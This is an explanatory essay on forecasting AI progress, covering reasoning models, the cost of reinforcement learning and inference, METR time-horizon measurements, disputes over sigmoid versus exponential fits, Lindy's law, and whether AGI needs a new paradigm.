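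The model can be trained without examples of good reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by rewarding it only for correct answers and for following a simple format. Its success rate on a mathematics competition rose from about 16 to 71 per cent. Its answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands as it began to check its work and try other approaches.

Longer answers help because a model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token. A model with N parameters does roughly 2N operations per token, so one with 100 billion parameters does about 2 trillion operations in a 10-token answer and 2 quadrillion in a 10,000-token one. The model can also use what it has already written, as a person uses scratch paper. Another way to use more compute is to make many attempts and take the most common answer. When OpenAI did this with 64 attempts per problem, o1's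 score rose from 74 to 83 per cent.

Reinforcement learning helps models make good use of extra thinking time. Without it, a model given room for a longer answer often repeats itself or sticks with an early mistake. But this training needs an automatic way to check answers, which is easy to provide in mathematics and programming and hard for a business plan or a novel.

### Did reasoning models speed up progress?

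An Epoch AI analysis with data up to December 2025 found that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, a speed-up of roughly 90 per cent. A later Epoch AI analysis, with data up to September 2026, found that the best reasoning models gained 14 points a year and the best conventional models gained 6.

The earlier analysis dated the change to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, which seems to count against reasoning models as the cause. Much of the discrepancy could come from the dating method. On Epoch AI's two separate trend lines, reasoning models started in September 2024 with a lead of 4.7 points, about nine months of progress at the conventional rate. A single bent line can't jump, so it has to bend early to reach the higher level. The reasoning line, extended backwards, meets the conventional one in early February 2024.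 A fit without a jump could therefore put the change several months too early, even if reasoning models had caused all of it.

They probably didn't, because conventional models were also speeding up. Claude 3 Opus scored only 0.3 points more than GPT-4 had almost a year before. In the following year, the best score for a conventional model rose by 11 points. The average of 6 points a year therefore combines a nearly flat year and a fast one, and the fast one began before anyone could use o1-preview. GPT-4 may have been unusually far ahead in 2023, so that other companies needed a year to catch up. Better training data and heavier use of reinforcement learning may also have helped.

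The two groups are also not independent. DeepSeek used an early version of R1 to help train its conventional model V3, so some of the late gains in conventional models came from reasoning models. The index is also too imprecise to show what happened in a particular month, as its 90 per cent interval for GPT-4 runs from 121 to 130.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration on four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each predicted later results. Separate straight lines for reasoning and conventional models gave the best forecasts on three measures, while a single straight line did best on the fourth, WeirdML. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. It also has only about a year of results from before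 reasoning models, so a change in trend could easily go undetected.

The three measures that sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much, and that several changes arrived within a few months of each other. *General capability* raises the more basic objection that the size of a point on the index depends on modelling assumptions, as with IQ, and that the tests themselves depend partly on which models people are trying to compare. "90 per cent faster" therefore describes test scores on one scale and doesn't show that AI became useful 90 per cent faster.

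The later trend has at least passed one test. Epoch AI fitted it to models released up to June 2026, and extending that trend gives a score of 165.3 for early September. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 167.

### Did reasoning replace pretraining?

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord writes that the scaling-up of pretraining "stalled out" and that reinforcement learning began a new era. The best evidence for this is GPT-5, which scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 even though Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that it had used less total training compute.

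Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes the same events as an addition, explaining that sometimes "a new type of scaling is added to the training process" (quoted in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*). Training compute kept growing across the industry, according to Stanford HAI. Reported parameter counts stayed near one trillion for three years, but the leading laboratories had stopped publishing theirs. In November 2025 Google DeepMind credited better pretraining for much of the improvement in Gemini 3, but it published no breakdown that would let outsiders check this.

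A better pretrained model also reduces the compute that reinforcement learning needs. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, describes an experiment in which a larger model matched a smaller one while using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. A company that stopped improving its pretrained models would therefore need more compute for every later gain. Reinforcement learning is better described as an addition to pretraining than as a replacement for it, although for a year or so it produced most of the visible progress.

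In December 2024, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are often sceptical about AI companies' claims, wrote with their colleague Benedikt Ströbl that it was premature to declare model scaling dead. They noted that industry leaders had changed their story within months, and thought that insiders' predictions deserved little weight in either direction. They also expected extra thinking time to help models most on problems with clear right answers. Both points have held up fairly well.

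### The cost of thinking longer

A company pays for training once, but it pays for reasoning on every question. If a million questions need 10,000 tokens each, at $10 per million tokens, they cost $100,000 to answer. If the next gain in quality requires answers 100 times as long, the same questions cost $10 million.

Ord argues that most of the recent gains come from longer answers, with much smaller improvements at a fixed length. If so, staying on the trend would require the cost of each use to keep multiplying. Drawing on OpenAI's published results, he adds in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

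Companies could afford such increases at first because they had been using very little compute for reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, a hundredfold increase only doubles the total cost of training. The next hundredfold increase makes the total about 50 times larger. Ord concludes that further increases will soon be impractical, and that most later gains will have to come from longer and more expensive answers.

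He attributes the inefficiency to sparse feedback. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write 10,000 tokens and then get feedback only on whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. But that bit concerns what the developers care about, whereas much of what a model learns from ordinary text has nothing to do with solving problems. R1-Zero improved enormously with feedback this sparse.

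Epoch AI published a reply that accepts part of this argument, agreeing that when a model can already solve a task with more thinking, paying for that thinking is often cheaper than paying for more training. But the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly, so the expense may not last. According to the reply, there is also little data on how reinforcement learning scales, the method has probably become more efficient since o1 and o3, and it can let models solve tasks that no amount of thinking time would have solved before.

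The cost of a high score on one set of visual puzzles fell nearly 400-fold in a year. ARC Prize, the organization behind the puzzles, estimated that an early version of o3 scored 88 per cent in December 2024 at about $4,500 per puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 per cent at under $12 per puzzle. That drop is probably larger than usual, since companies had worked hard on this test.

Ord and Epoch AI are partly discussing different prices. The price of matching an earlier best result can fall sharply even as the price of achieving the current best result rises. The first price is the relevant one for predicting when AI will be cheap enough for routine office work, while Ord's argument matters more for forecasting the best results AI will achieve.

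### How far can reinforcement learning go?

The shape of the curve matters a great deal here. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted success rates with a sigmoid:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, B is the steepness, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. If a model starts at 20 per cent and has a ceiling of 60 per cent, with B = 1, increasing compute from a tenth of C_mid to C_mid adds 16 percentage points. The next tenfold increase adds another 16, and the one after that adds only 3.

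The first two steps gave no reason to expect the third to be so small. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that the curve usually flattens only very late, beyond most researchers' budgets. In mathematics, a sigmoid and a straight line on a logarithmic scale both gave reliable predictions up to about twice the compute used to fit them, while coding and planning tasks were less predictable. Developers planning a tenfold increase in compute would need predictions that hold over a much larger range.

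A ceiling of this kind applies to one model and one set of problems. Starting from a larger model can raise it, and training on harder problems can lead to further improvement. The sigmoid shows that a particular training run will stop producing gains, but the method may still produce more.

In 2025 Epoch AI gave a different reason to expect a slowdown. Progress in reasoning models could slow within as little as a year, according to *Improvements in ‘reasoning’ AI models may slow down soon, analysis finds*, a press account of its analysis. OpenAI had used about ten times as much compute to train o3 as o1. Increases like that can continue only until reinforcement learning takes up a large share of all training compute. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can grow no faster than the total.

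The index doesn't show the slowdown yet. The best score rose by about 15 points a year between the release of o1-preview and that of GPT-5 in August 2025, and at about the same rate from then until June 2026. The simplest version of the prediction, that a slowdown would be visible by mid-2026, was therefore wrong. The argument about compute could still be right, because companies don't publish how much compute they use for reinforcement learning. They may have found more efficient methods, or they may not have reached the limit.

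### The AI100 report

The most prominent recent statement that scaling is running into limits comes from the *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (AI100), a Stanford project in which a panel of experts assesses the field every five years. Its third report appeared on 10 November 2026. The 12 panel members included Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker, who had both written about limits to AI progress. According to *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026), the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but finds that it now faces shortages of data and computing power. The panel sees the frontier shifting towards reasoning and inference compute as a result.

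Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that the study's panel finds computing power for the largest models too expensive. The panel expects the next phase to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason. It also writes that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise us as much as the last five did, although the headline suggests stagnation.

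The panel's finding about data is well supported and agrees with the estimate by Villalobos and colleagues. Its claim about cost fits less well with what companies were doing, since their spending on chips and data centres was still rising in 2026. High costs will eventually limit training runs, but whether a run is "too expensive" depends on revenue, and the panel itself judges that AI "is not yet paying its way".

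Measured progress had not slowed. Globaia summarizes a METR assessment, published five days before the AI100 report, that estimated the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index and included unreleased models. It acknowledged that the public had to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal, so the estimate is weaker evidence than scores on models that anyone can test.

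A shift to reasoning does little to relieve the shortage of computing power, because longer answers run on the same kinds of chips as training, and popular models produce them for millions of people. Of the three advances the panel hoped for next, smarter algorithms and smaller models would reduce demand for chips, but more time to reason would increase it.

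## Can the data show that AI progress is about to level off?

Measured AI progress had not slowed by late 2026, but that doesn't rule out a plateau soon, because the early part of an S-curve gives little information about its ceiling.

### Two curves with the same past

Call the exponential that an S-curve follows at first E(t), and call the ceiling L. The logistic formula is then equivalent to

y(t) = E(t) / (1 + E(t)/L)

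so the S-curve is lower than the exponential by a factor of 1 + E/L. While E is a hundredth of the ceiling, the gap is 1 per cent. The table follows a hypothetical quantity that has been doubling every four months and has now reached about an hour.

| Months from now | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 100 hours | S-curve, ceiling 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| −24 | 0.9 min | 0.9 min | 0.9 min |
| −12 | 7.5 min | 7.5 min | 7.4 min |
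| 0 | 60 min | 59 min | 55 min |
| 12 | 8 hours | 7.4 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 26 | 91 hours | 48 hours | 9 hours |

The exponential and the lower S-curve differ by 10 per cent today, but by a factor of ten in 26 months. The higher S-curve's ceiling is ten times the lower one's, but today the two curves differ by only about five minutes. If the latest measurement were five minutes too low, a forecaster could mistake the higher S-curve for the lower one. If it were slightly above 60 minutes, the best fit would have no ceiling.

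Real measurements of AI are much less precise than that. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, as 4.9 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.7 to 10.4. METR's measurements are the usual data for this debate, but METR doesn't fit logistic curves to them. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR has seen no sign of slowing, and that small differences in early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes".

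### How METR measures time horizons

A *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR pays software engineers and other specialists to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. For each system, METR fits the curve

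ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and α and β are fitted constants. The 50 per cent horizon is the value of t at which the right-hand side is zero. The 80 per cent horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter.

A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works, which is usually less than two hours. It also doesn't mean that the AI can do any two-hour job, because nearly all the tasks involve software, come with complete instructions and have answers that a program can check. METR describes the human times as those of a new hire or a freelancer, since somebody who already knew the project would be faster. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

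In its original 2025 study, METR found that the 50 per cent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The rate depends on the period and on the tasks. For models released since 2023, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 165 days with its first set of tasks and 131 days with a larger set. The larger set raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55 per cent and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent. Since this change of tasks made the trend steeper, another could make it flatter, so an apparent slowdown that coincides with a new set of tasks may be due to the tasks rather than to slower progress.

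### A sigmoid fitted in February 2026

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) made the best-known case that the same data could support a plateau. They fitted a sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

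Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid by minimizing the squared error in minutes. This makes a 20 per cent miss on GPT-5, whose horizon is 137 minutes, count more than a thousand times as much as a 20 per cent miss on GPT-4, whose horizon is about 4 minutes. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models, and their horizons over little more than a year look much like a straight line. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a 20 per cent miss the same weight for any model. Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, but acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because the two curves minimize different errors.

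Their second model separates base ability from reasoning:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date, b is base ability and r is reasoning ability, which is zero for models that don't reason. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each contribution. Ge and colleagues modelled each ability as a sigmoid, with inflection points on 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. They also proved that multiplying several evenly spaced sigmoids gives rapid growth that weakens as each one flattens, then a plateau after the last one does.

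The second model has to level off because it has only two components, each with a ceiling. A third method would add another sigmoid and move the plateau. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the forecast depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will arrive, and they leave that question to others. The date for base ability is also doubtful, since conventional models were improving faster on the Epoch Capabilities Index around then than they had the year before.

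The first curve failed quickly. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, and this one passed close to GPT-5's 137 minutes two months later. Allowing for the largest miss consistent with the reported error, its ceiling can't have been above about 5 hours. On METR's newer set of tasks, which raised GPT-5's figure by 55 per cent, that corresponds to about 8 hours. Metavert lists these results from METR's data:

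| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours | 49 min |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours | 66 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours | 70 min |

Ge and colleagues' data stop at a model released a few days before Opus 4.5, although METR had added Opus 4.5 to its chart in December 2025. Opus 4.6 exceeded the ceiling, but its interval is wide enough to leave some doubt. There is much less doubt about Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives its 80 per cent horizon as about 4 hours. The 50 per cent horizons in the table are five to ten times the 80 per cent ones, so the 50 per cent horizon for Mythos would be between 20 and 40 hours.

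The exact number is too uncertain to rely on. When METR added Mythos, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The longest tasks are about 30 hours, and few are that long. Once a model succeeds at most of them, estimating where its success rate would fall to 50 per cent requires extrapolating beyond the tasks it attempted.

Ge and colleagues said they aimed to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. The version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, has a more confident title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. Their sigmoid fit went wrong almost at once, which is good evidence against the claim that growth had already passed its inflection point. But because the fit failed so quickly,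 it doesn't count against their broader claim that these data can't settle the matter.

### Four curves that fit equally well

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* supports that broader claim with a more careful method, *item response theory*, which examiners developed to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions together. Each AI system gets an ability score, and each task gets a difficulty that depends on how long it takes a human, plus a random part, because two one-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. The analysis tests four paths for ability over time, which all fit METR's data about equally well but lead to very different forecasts. The table gives the mean date at which a system would have an even chance of completing a task of each length, with 95 per cent intervals.

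| Path of ability | One-month task | 125-year task |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential growth in the horizon) | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

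Some forecasters use a horizon of 125 years as the threshold for fully automated programming. Under the linear path, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, close to METR's own estimate.

In a reply, a member of METR's staff suggested that older data, going back to GPT-2 in 2019, would favour the linear path or a slightly steeper power law. A second run with all the data still found little difference in fit, although a single smooth curve fitted the change of pace around 2024 poorly. The intervals are also too narrow, because the analysis treats the human times as exact. A statistician who works with METR recalled that people had completed and timed only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks. The times for the others are estimates, and these tasks matter most for detecting a change in the trend.

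The reanalysis also claimed that METR's 80 per cent horizons were about ten times too long, while the statistician's own model gave horizons about twice as long as METR's. This disagreement is about the current level of ability. Because growth is so fast, even a tenfold error in that level moves the forecast dates by only about a year.

Time horizon is also an uneven measure of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty rises fairly steadily on a logarithmic time scale, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold gain on METR's chart.

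The same thing could happen in reverse with longer tasks. Suppose an AI's ability keeps rising steadily, but above 30 hours each doubling of task length adds twice as much difficulty as it does below. The horizon would then take twice as long to double, and the chart would show a slowdown even though the AI was still improving at the same rate. Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting ability directly as a check. Their own plot gave nearly the same line as METR's, so the flat stretch can't account for the growth up to May 2026.

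### Calling the end too early

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay on sigmoids collects forecasts that a trend was about to flatten. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates in various countries would soon level off, but they kept falling at much the same pace. A long series of projections showed the growth of solar power flattening from the year each was made, but each time it continued. Alexander attributes these projections to a "World Energy Organization", but "WEO" in the chart stands for the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*, which presents its figures as scenarios, not forecasts. He puts Ge and colleagues' paper first in his list, and the next model released was far above that paper's curve.

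Alexander concludes that a trend that must flatten eventually won't necessarily flatten when someone analyses it. That is true, but he chose cases in which forecasters had predicted a levelling off too early. Someone could support the opposite conclusion by listing people who expected airliners to keep getting faster after 1960. Birth rates and solar installations also have little in common with AI test scores, so his examples show that this mistake is easy to make, but not how common it is.

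Simple extrapolation has recently been too cautious for AI as well. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a researcher at METR, describes software forecasts made in January 2026 that seemed much too conservative a month later. At the 2019 to 2025 pace, the leading time horizon would have reached somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 reached more than half of that in February.

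Another forecast, based on data up to April 2026, covered tasks that models must answer without first writing out any reasoning. It predicted a time horizon above 7 minutes by 2028 and about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same forecasters, puts the horizon of OpenAI's September 2026 model at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because the model solved nearly everything in their test. Neither case proves that growth will continue, but treating an exponential as the most optimistic possibility can also be a mistake.

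### Lindy's law

Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it. For people who don't understand the causes, he recommends *Lindy's law*, the rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will probably last about as long again as it already has. He dates the rapid improvement of AI to 2019, so in 2026 the trend was seven years old and should continue for another seven. He puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22 per cent.

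The formula behind that figure follows from one assumption, that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the trend's total lifetime T. If the trend is t years old, the fraction of its life that has passed, t/T, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least s more years if T is at least t + s, which means that t/T is at most t/(t + s). Hence

P(lasts s more years, given age t) = t / (t + s)

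With t = 7 and s = 2, the chance of lasting another two years is 7/9, or 78 per cent, so the chance of ending sooner is 22 per cent. The chance of lasting another seven years is one half.

Alexander writes that the trend should last another seven years "on average". He can only mean the median, because the mean of this distribution is infinite. The formula gives a 10 per cent chance of lasting another 63 years and a 1 per cent chance of lasting another 693, and the contributions of such long durations to the mean add up without limit. The distribution belongs to the *Pareto* family, in which the chance that a trend already t years old lasts another s years is t/(t + s) raised to some power. Squaring t/(t + s) gives a mean of seven more years, but then the chance of an end within two years is 40 per cent. We can't tell from seven years of AI progress which power is right.

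The answer also depends heavily on when the trend began:

| Starting point | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 14 years | 13% |
| The transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
| Alexander's "scaling era", 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Faster growth on Epoch AI's index, April 2024 | 2 years | 50% |

The last row may be the right one by Alexander's own rule, because he measures a trend's age from the last time it changed shape. Any acceleration counts as a change of shape, including the next one. The 50 per cent is then the chance that the trend either speeds up or slows down, and a forecaster can't use the formula to work out how much of it to assign to levelling off.

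The present is also probably not a random moment in the trend. People ask how long AI progress can last partly because it has become so fast and expensive, and either the speed or the expense could be a sign that the trend is in its late stages. By comparison, the record of plateaus in other technologies implied about a 4 per cent chance of stalling each year, or roughly 8 per cent over two years. That sample has problems too, but it at least comes from observed cases.

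What forecasters know about the inputs to AI progress should take precedence over the formula. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the METR report that found faster progress at Anthropic, also considered what might stop it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. Lindy's law gives a seven-year-old trend a 12.5 per cent chance of ending within a year, and a forecaster who trusted METR's finding would estimate a lower chance. But the finding deserves only moderate trust, because METR said that its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work and that it was not confident in this conclusion. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

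Lindy's law gives the trend a 37 per cent chance of lasting more than 12 years. But the cost of the largest training run could not triple every year for that long, so the trend could last only if progress stopped depending on that growth in spending. Overall, the trend is probably less likely to end in the next year than Lindy's law implies, and more likely to end in the 2030s unless something replaces the growth in spending.

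Alexander asks anyone who claims that AI will never reach some dangerous level either to present a model of what drives progress or to explain why they don't accept Lindy's law. This is a reasonable demand, but it applies equally to people who are confident that the trend will continue. The formula gives only even odds that it will continue for the next seven years.

### A real slowdown or a saturated test?

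After May 2026, METR's chart could not have shown a slowdown even if one had begun, because the tasks had become too easy for the leading models. To fix this, METR added harder tasks in November and checked whether newer models still did better than older ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) states in its full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, mainly on tasks whose answers a program can check.

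Models did worse where the work required judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models could improve a great deal before producing one useful design, and their score would stay at zero until then, so this result doesn't show that they have reached a limit. A test on which every model scores 100 can't register improvement either. To detect progress or a lack of it, METR would also need to grade the failed designs.

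Tests are most informative when the best models succeed about half the time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an example from real work. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of its agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 per cent. These rates were far enough below 100 per cent that a halt in progress would have been visible. Researchers may give agents harder work as they come to trust them, which would hold the rates down.

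Naam draws a less favourable conclusion from the same company's data. He calculates that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, a small fraction of what METR's trend implies. He also finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend. His evidence that tests exaggerate what AI can do in practice is strong, but his evidence about growth is weaker because four months is only about one doubling at METR's recent pace, and measurements like these can easily miss a factor of two.

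Both findings can be true if agents have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. METR's figures fit this pattern. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50 per cent horizon rose 2.4-fold and the 80 per cent horizon only 1.4-fold. A forecaster should therefore choose the success rate in advance, because someone who needs AI to work unsupervised could see a slowdown while someone who checks every result sees rapid progress.

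A halt would take time to confirm. If the horizon has been doubling every four months and stops growing, it will be half the expected value after four months and an eighth after a year. METR's upper limit for Opus 4.6 is five times its best estimate, so a result at half the expected value means little, but one at an eighth would be hard to attribute to error. If the doubling time instead lengthened to eight months, the horizon would take two years to fall that far behind.

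The case for a real levelling-off would be strong if scores stopped rising for the same year on several tests where higher scores were still possible, and if new models also did no better than old ones on newly added tasks. Companies would also have to be increasing their computing power and research staff during that year. If they were cutting back, the flat scores might only reflect the cuts.

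## How should a forecast treat a method that does not yet exist?

If today's methods level off before AI reaches some target, the date it gets there depends on a method that nobody has built yet. Some forecasters still extend the old trend. Others leave the date open, expect a sudden jump, or expect progress to slow as spending stops growing. The target is usually *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly a system that can do any mental work a person can. People use the term loosely, so forecasters who disagree about the date may also have different targets in mind.

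### Extending the trend through the change

Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) responds to a common argument that large language models can never become AGI, so AGI needs a new paradigm and must be far away. He mainly disputes that needing a new paradigm means AGI is far away. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning too. The sceptics he has in mind mostly object to the transformer, which came later. So the missing idea might be about as large as the transformer, or at worst as large as deep learning.

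To estimate the wait, he uses Lindy's law. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the law gives even odds of another advance of that size within nine years and a 3/(9 + 3) = 25 per cent chance within three. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a 25 per cent chance of an advance that large within about five years. People who expect language models to reach AGI by themselves often give similar dates.

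Alexander also argues that companies won't risk a new paradigm while larger language models keep improving. If the improvement stops, he expects "a few months of confusion" while they try out proposals they already have, and then progress at the same rate from the level where it stopped. If he is right, a forecaster can extrapolate the current trend without assuming that the current method will keep working.

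### A missing idea with no date

Yann LeCun, who left Meta to start a company called AMI Labs, thinks AI still needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs". LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, go through his reasons. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is finite. Nobody knows how to do that for every possible next frame of a video, and many details of the frame are unpredictable anyway. LeCun wants the system to discard them. In his design, the *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), an encoder E turns each input into a shorter description, and a predictor P works only with the descriptions. In its simplest form, training reduces the error

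‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖²

where x is what the system has observed and y is what it has to predict. An encoder that gives every input the same description brings this error to zero without learning anything, and preventing that is the main difficulty.

LeCun wants to use such predictions to build a *world model*, which predicts what will happen if the system takes a certain action. The system could then plan by searching for actions that lead to a goal. Some language models write many answers and pick the best, which he regards as a very primitive kind of search.

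His own expectations about methods have a mixed record. He had worked on predicting video for at least ten years, hoping that a system would learn how the world works that way, and was surprised that simple prediction worked so well for text. He gives no date for the breakthroughs he thinks are missing, but says an idea can take five to thirty years to change an industry, as deep learning did. Yet mobile speech recognition switched to neural networks within 18 months of the first papers that showed an improvement. The longer figure includes the time between the idea and its first clear win. A forecaster who sees a successor beat the old method on a real task can expect companies to adopt it quickly, but nobody has a good way to predict how long an idea will take to reach that point.

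In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2022) put the chance that AI needs a new paradigm at 90 per cent, compared with Alexander's 60. He also gave an 80 per cent chance that the solution would include symbol manipulation, the explicit rules and propositions of older AI, compared with Alexander's 34. These estimates are hard to score because Marcus was willing to count a language model as a new paradigm if it were only one component of a larger system with writable memory. Many AI products of 2026 keep notes in files and run code, so Marcus could claim them as the shift he predicted, while Alexander could call them better-trained language models. Marcus wrote that both camps might declare victory if the first AGI were a hybrid.

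In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that AI was leaving an age of scaling. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) gives his dates as roughly 2012 to 2020 for research, 2020 to 2025 for scaling, and research again from 2026. According to The Decoder (2025), he then clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. If he is right, test scores could stay on trend for years while AI never acquired the missing ability. A forecaster who extrapolated the scores would then predict them correctly but still be wrong about AGI, and there would be no plateau to warn them.

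### A successor that arrives suddenly

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, also expects language models to fall short of AGI, but he thinks their successor could go from obscurity to *superintelligence*, an ability far above any human's, in two years or less. He takes the human brain as proof that a much better learning method exists. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units with a similar layered structure, and the genome is too small to hold a separate design for every skill. People learned farming, science and rocketry with the same brain design, which did not evolve for any of them. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which researchers have not yet found.

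His estimates are far from most other people's. He guesses that such a method could reach human level on about one gaming graphics chip, with less than a thousandth of the training compute that language models used in 2022. He estimates that going from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. By his account, *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario built around language models, allows millions of person-years for the same progress.

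The speed follows from how he thinks the method would learn. A language model becomes useful early because it imitates human writing, but it has more difficulty going beyond what people know. The new method would have to learn from scratch, so most of the research would come before it could do anything impressive. Whatever then brought it to human level would soon take it further. His analogy is AlphaZero. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and after three days of training could beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. But a Go program can play millions of exactly simulated games against itself, each with a clear winner. Nobody has a simulator like that for running a company, so the rapid progress of these programs is weak evidence about a general learner.

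Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when somebody could have invented them years earlier. His exceptions include Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases. AI Impacts' record of sudden jumps supports this, because measures of how well a product served its main purpose seldom jumped. That record is a good reason to give his scenario a low starting probability.

Patel expects a slower arrival. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* identifies the missing ability as *continual learning*, or picking up skills on the job as a person does. Patel thinks companies will get a weak version first and rivals will copy it within months, while human-level continual learning may take another 5 to 10 years. This fits the usual pattern of poor first versions. Byrnes would answer that his method will have poor versions too, but that hardly anyone will notice them because language models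 will be better at everything those versions can do. Specialists would then see years of slow progress where everyone else would see a jump, much as happened with neural networks and image recognition.

Byrnes also asks his critics to name an obstacle that would stall the new method for years after it had begun to do impressive work. Computing power is the obvious candidate, so his low estimate of how much the method would need matters a great deal. He admits that the estimate comes largely from his opinions about what the brain computes. LeCun, who shares Byrnes's doubts about language models, says that a handful of people working in secret could succeed "only" in "bad sci-fi movies".

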